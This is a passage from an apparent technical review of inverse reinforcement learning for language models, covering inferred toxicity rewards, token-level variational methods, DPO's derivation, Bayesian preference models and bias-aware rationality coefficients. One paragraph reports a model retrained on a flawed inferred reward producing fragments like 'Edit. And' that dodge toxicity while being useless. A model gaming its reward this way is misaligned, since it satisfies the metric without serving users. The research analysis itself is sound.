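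They also inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and tested how well several signals separated the resulting texts from unmarked ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance scored 0.86 to 0.88, the average inferred reward 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58. The classifier is a weak baseline because harmless words should not affect a toxicity score. A word that appeared often in the aligned model's training texts would be a more dangerous shortcut, and it might not look unfamiliar at all.

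The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline model with the posterior mean as the reward. With the posterior from any of rounds 2 to 5, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. With the posterior from round 1, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but are useless as answers. Retraining can expose a bad reward that looks acceptable when it is only used to rank existing texts.

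A successful retraining run shows that the inferred reward can reduce toxicity, but other rewards could do the same. The test also compares the result with training on the true reward, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is restrictive, that it depends on the quality of the features, and that they used small to mid-sized models with a classifier as the ground truth.

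### One token at a time

In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply the softmax to each token instead. The denominator has one term for each token in the vocabulary, which is manageable because language models already compute such a sum whenever they produce a token. They object that existing methods learn only the difference in reward between two texts, and that these methods assume the reward arrives only at the end of the text. Their method has one version for demonstrations and another for pairs of texts.

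Cai and Yuan (2026), in *X-KD*, use a similar method to train a small model on a larger model's output while inferring a reward for the larger one. The small model did better than those trained with two existing methods on summarisation, translation and arithmetic, but this does not show that the inferred reward is correct. Both papers adapt AVRIL, whose stated uncertainty depends heavily on a setting the user must choose. Even if the learner knew every token probability exactly, Cao and colleagues' result implies that the reward would still have one number for each state undetermined, and every possible beginning of a text is a separate state.

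### When people compare the texts

The two-option softmax has a firmer basis when someone actually compares the texts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two completions of a prompt and pick the better one. A learner fits a reward to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model on that reward. Sun and van der Schaar count this as inverse reinforcement learning because it infers an objective from human behaviour. The comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

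*Direct Preference Optimization* skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to give

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the toxicity example, the first term is 0.095 for clean text and −0.905 for toxic text, and β log Z(x) is 0.905. Adding them gives the original rewards of 1 and 0. A comparison depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the 0.905 cancels, leaving a difference of 1. The method can therefore train the policy directly on human comparisons without computing Z(x), which would require summing over all completions.

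The cancellation works because both texts answer the same prompt under the same reward, so it would not help a learner that must compare different rewards. The method also produces a single policy rather than a posterior. The survey's version of the derivation omits the reference model. This would raise the inferred gap in the example from 1 to 1.69, because the learner would mistake the reference model's existing tendency to write clean text for an effect of the reward.

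Sun and van der Schaar report that researchers traditionally chose the Bradley-Terry model on heuristic grounds. Simpler classifiers that label each text as preferred or not can also rank texts correctly, and often do better when the ratings are noisy. A ranking is enough to pick the best of several completions, but a Bayesian learner also needs a probability for each choice.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put a prior on the probability that a rater prefers one text to another. The model reads N example comparisons before it judges a new pair. With a uniform prior and a penalty weight of 1, the optimal prediction for a training pair is (1 + N)/(2 + N), or 67% after one example and 94% after 16. This keeps the predictions from rising to 100%, as they can in ordinary training. But at that optimum, the model's confidence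 depends on the number of examples, not their relevance.

### A different β for each comparison

Raters can make the same mistake repeatedly, like the person with the habit in the previous section. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, published in May 2026, therefore give each comparison its own rationality coefficient:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))).

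D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. As D rises past a threshold t, β falls from near 1 to near 0, and k sets how sharply it falls. D depends on the answer chosen as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a common mistake still counts fully.

Horter and colleagues simulated raters who often preferred biased answers, then trained a language model on the resulting reward. The main test used 2,900 prompts covering 29 biases. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training.

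| Biased choices for each correct choice | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better at three to one, because changing a fixed β only rescales the inferred reward. With a separate β for each comparison, the correct answer can receive the higher inferred reward if its β is more than three times that of the biased answer. At five to one, its β would have to be more than five times as large.

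On a smaller data set, the method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for fixed values. That test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the original model was not statistically significant.

Success depended on how well the language model judging the choices recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β result, but for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. Much of the information about which answers were correct therefore came from the judge and the labels rather than the raters. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override what people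 say they prefer risks paternalism.

The varying β also breaks the normalisation of the softmax. Suppose β is 0.9 if the rater picks the correct answer and 0.1 if they pick the biased one, and the correct answer is worth 1 more. The formula gives the two choices probabilities of 0.71 and 0.48, which add up to 1.19. With three biased choices for each correct one, the best fit is a reward gap of 1.68 in favour of the correct answer. If we divide each probability by their sum, the best fit becomes 1.68 in favour of the biased answer, because the normalised model has to reproduce the observed three-to-one ratio. The method works by giving less weight to choices that the judge rates as unreliable, so its formula is not a likelihood that gives a calibrated posterior in Bayesian inference.
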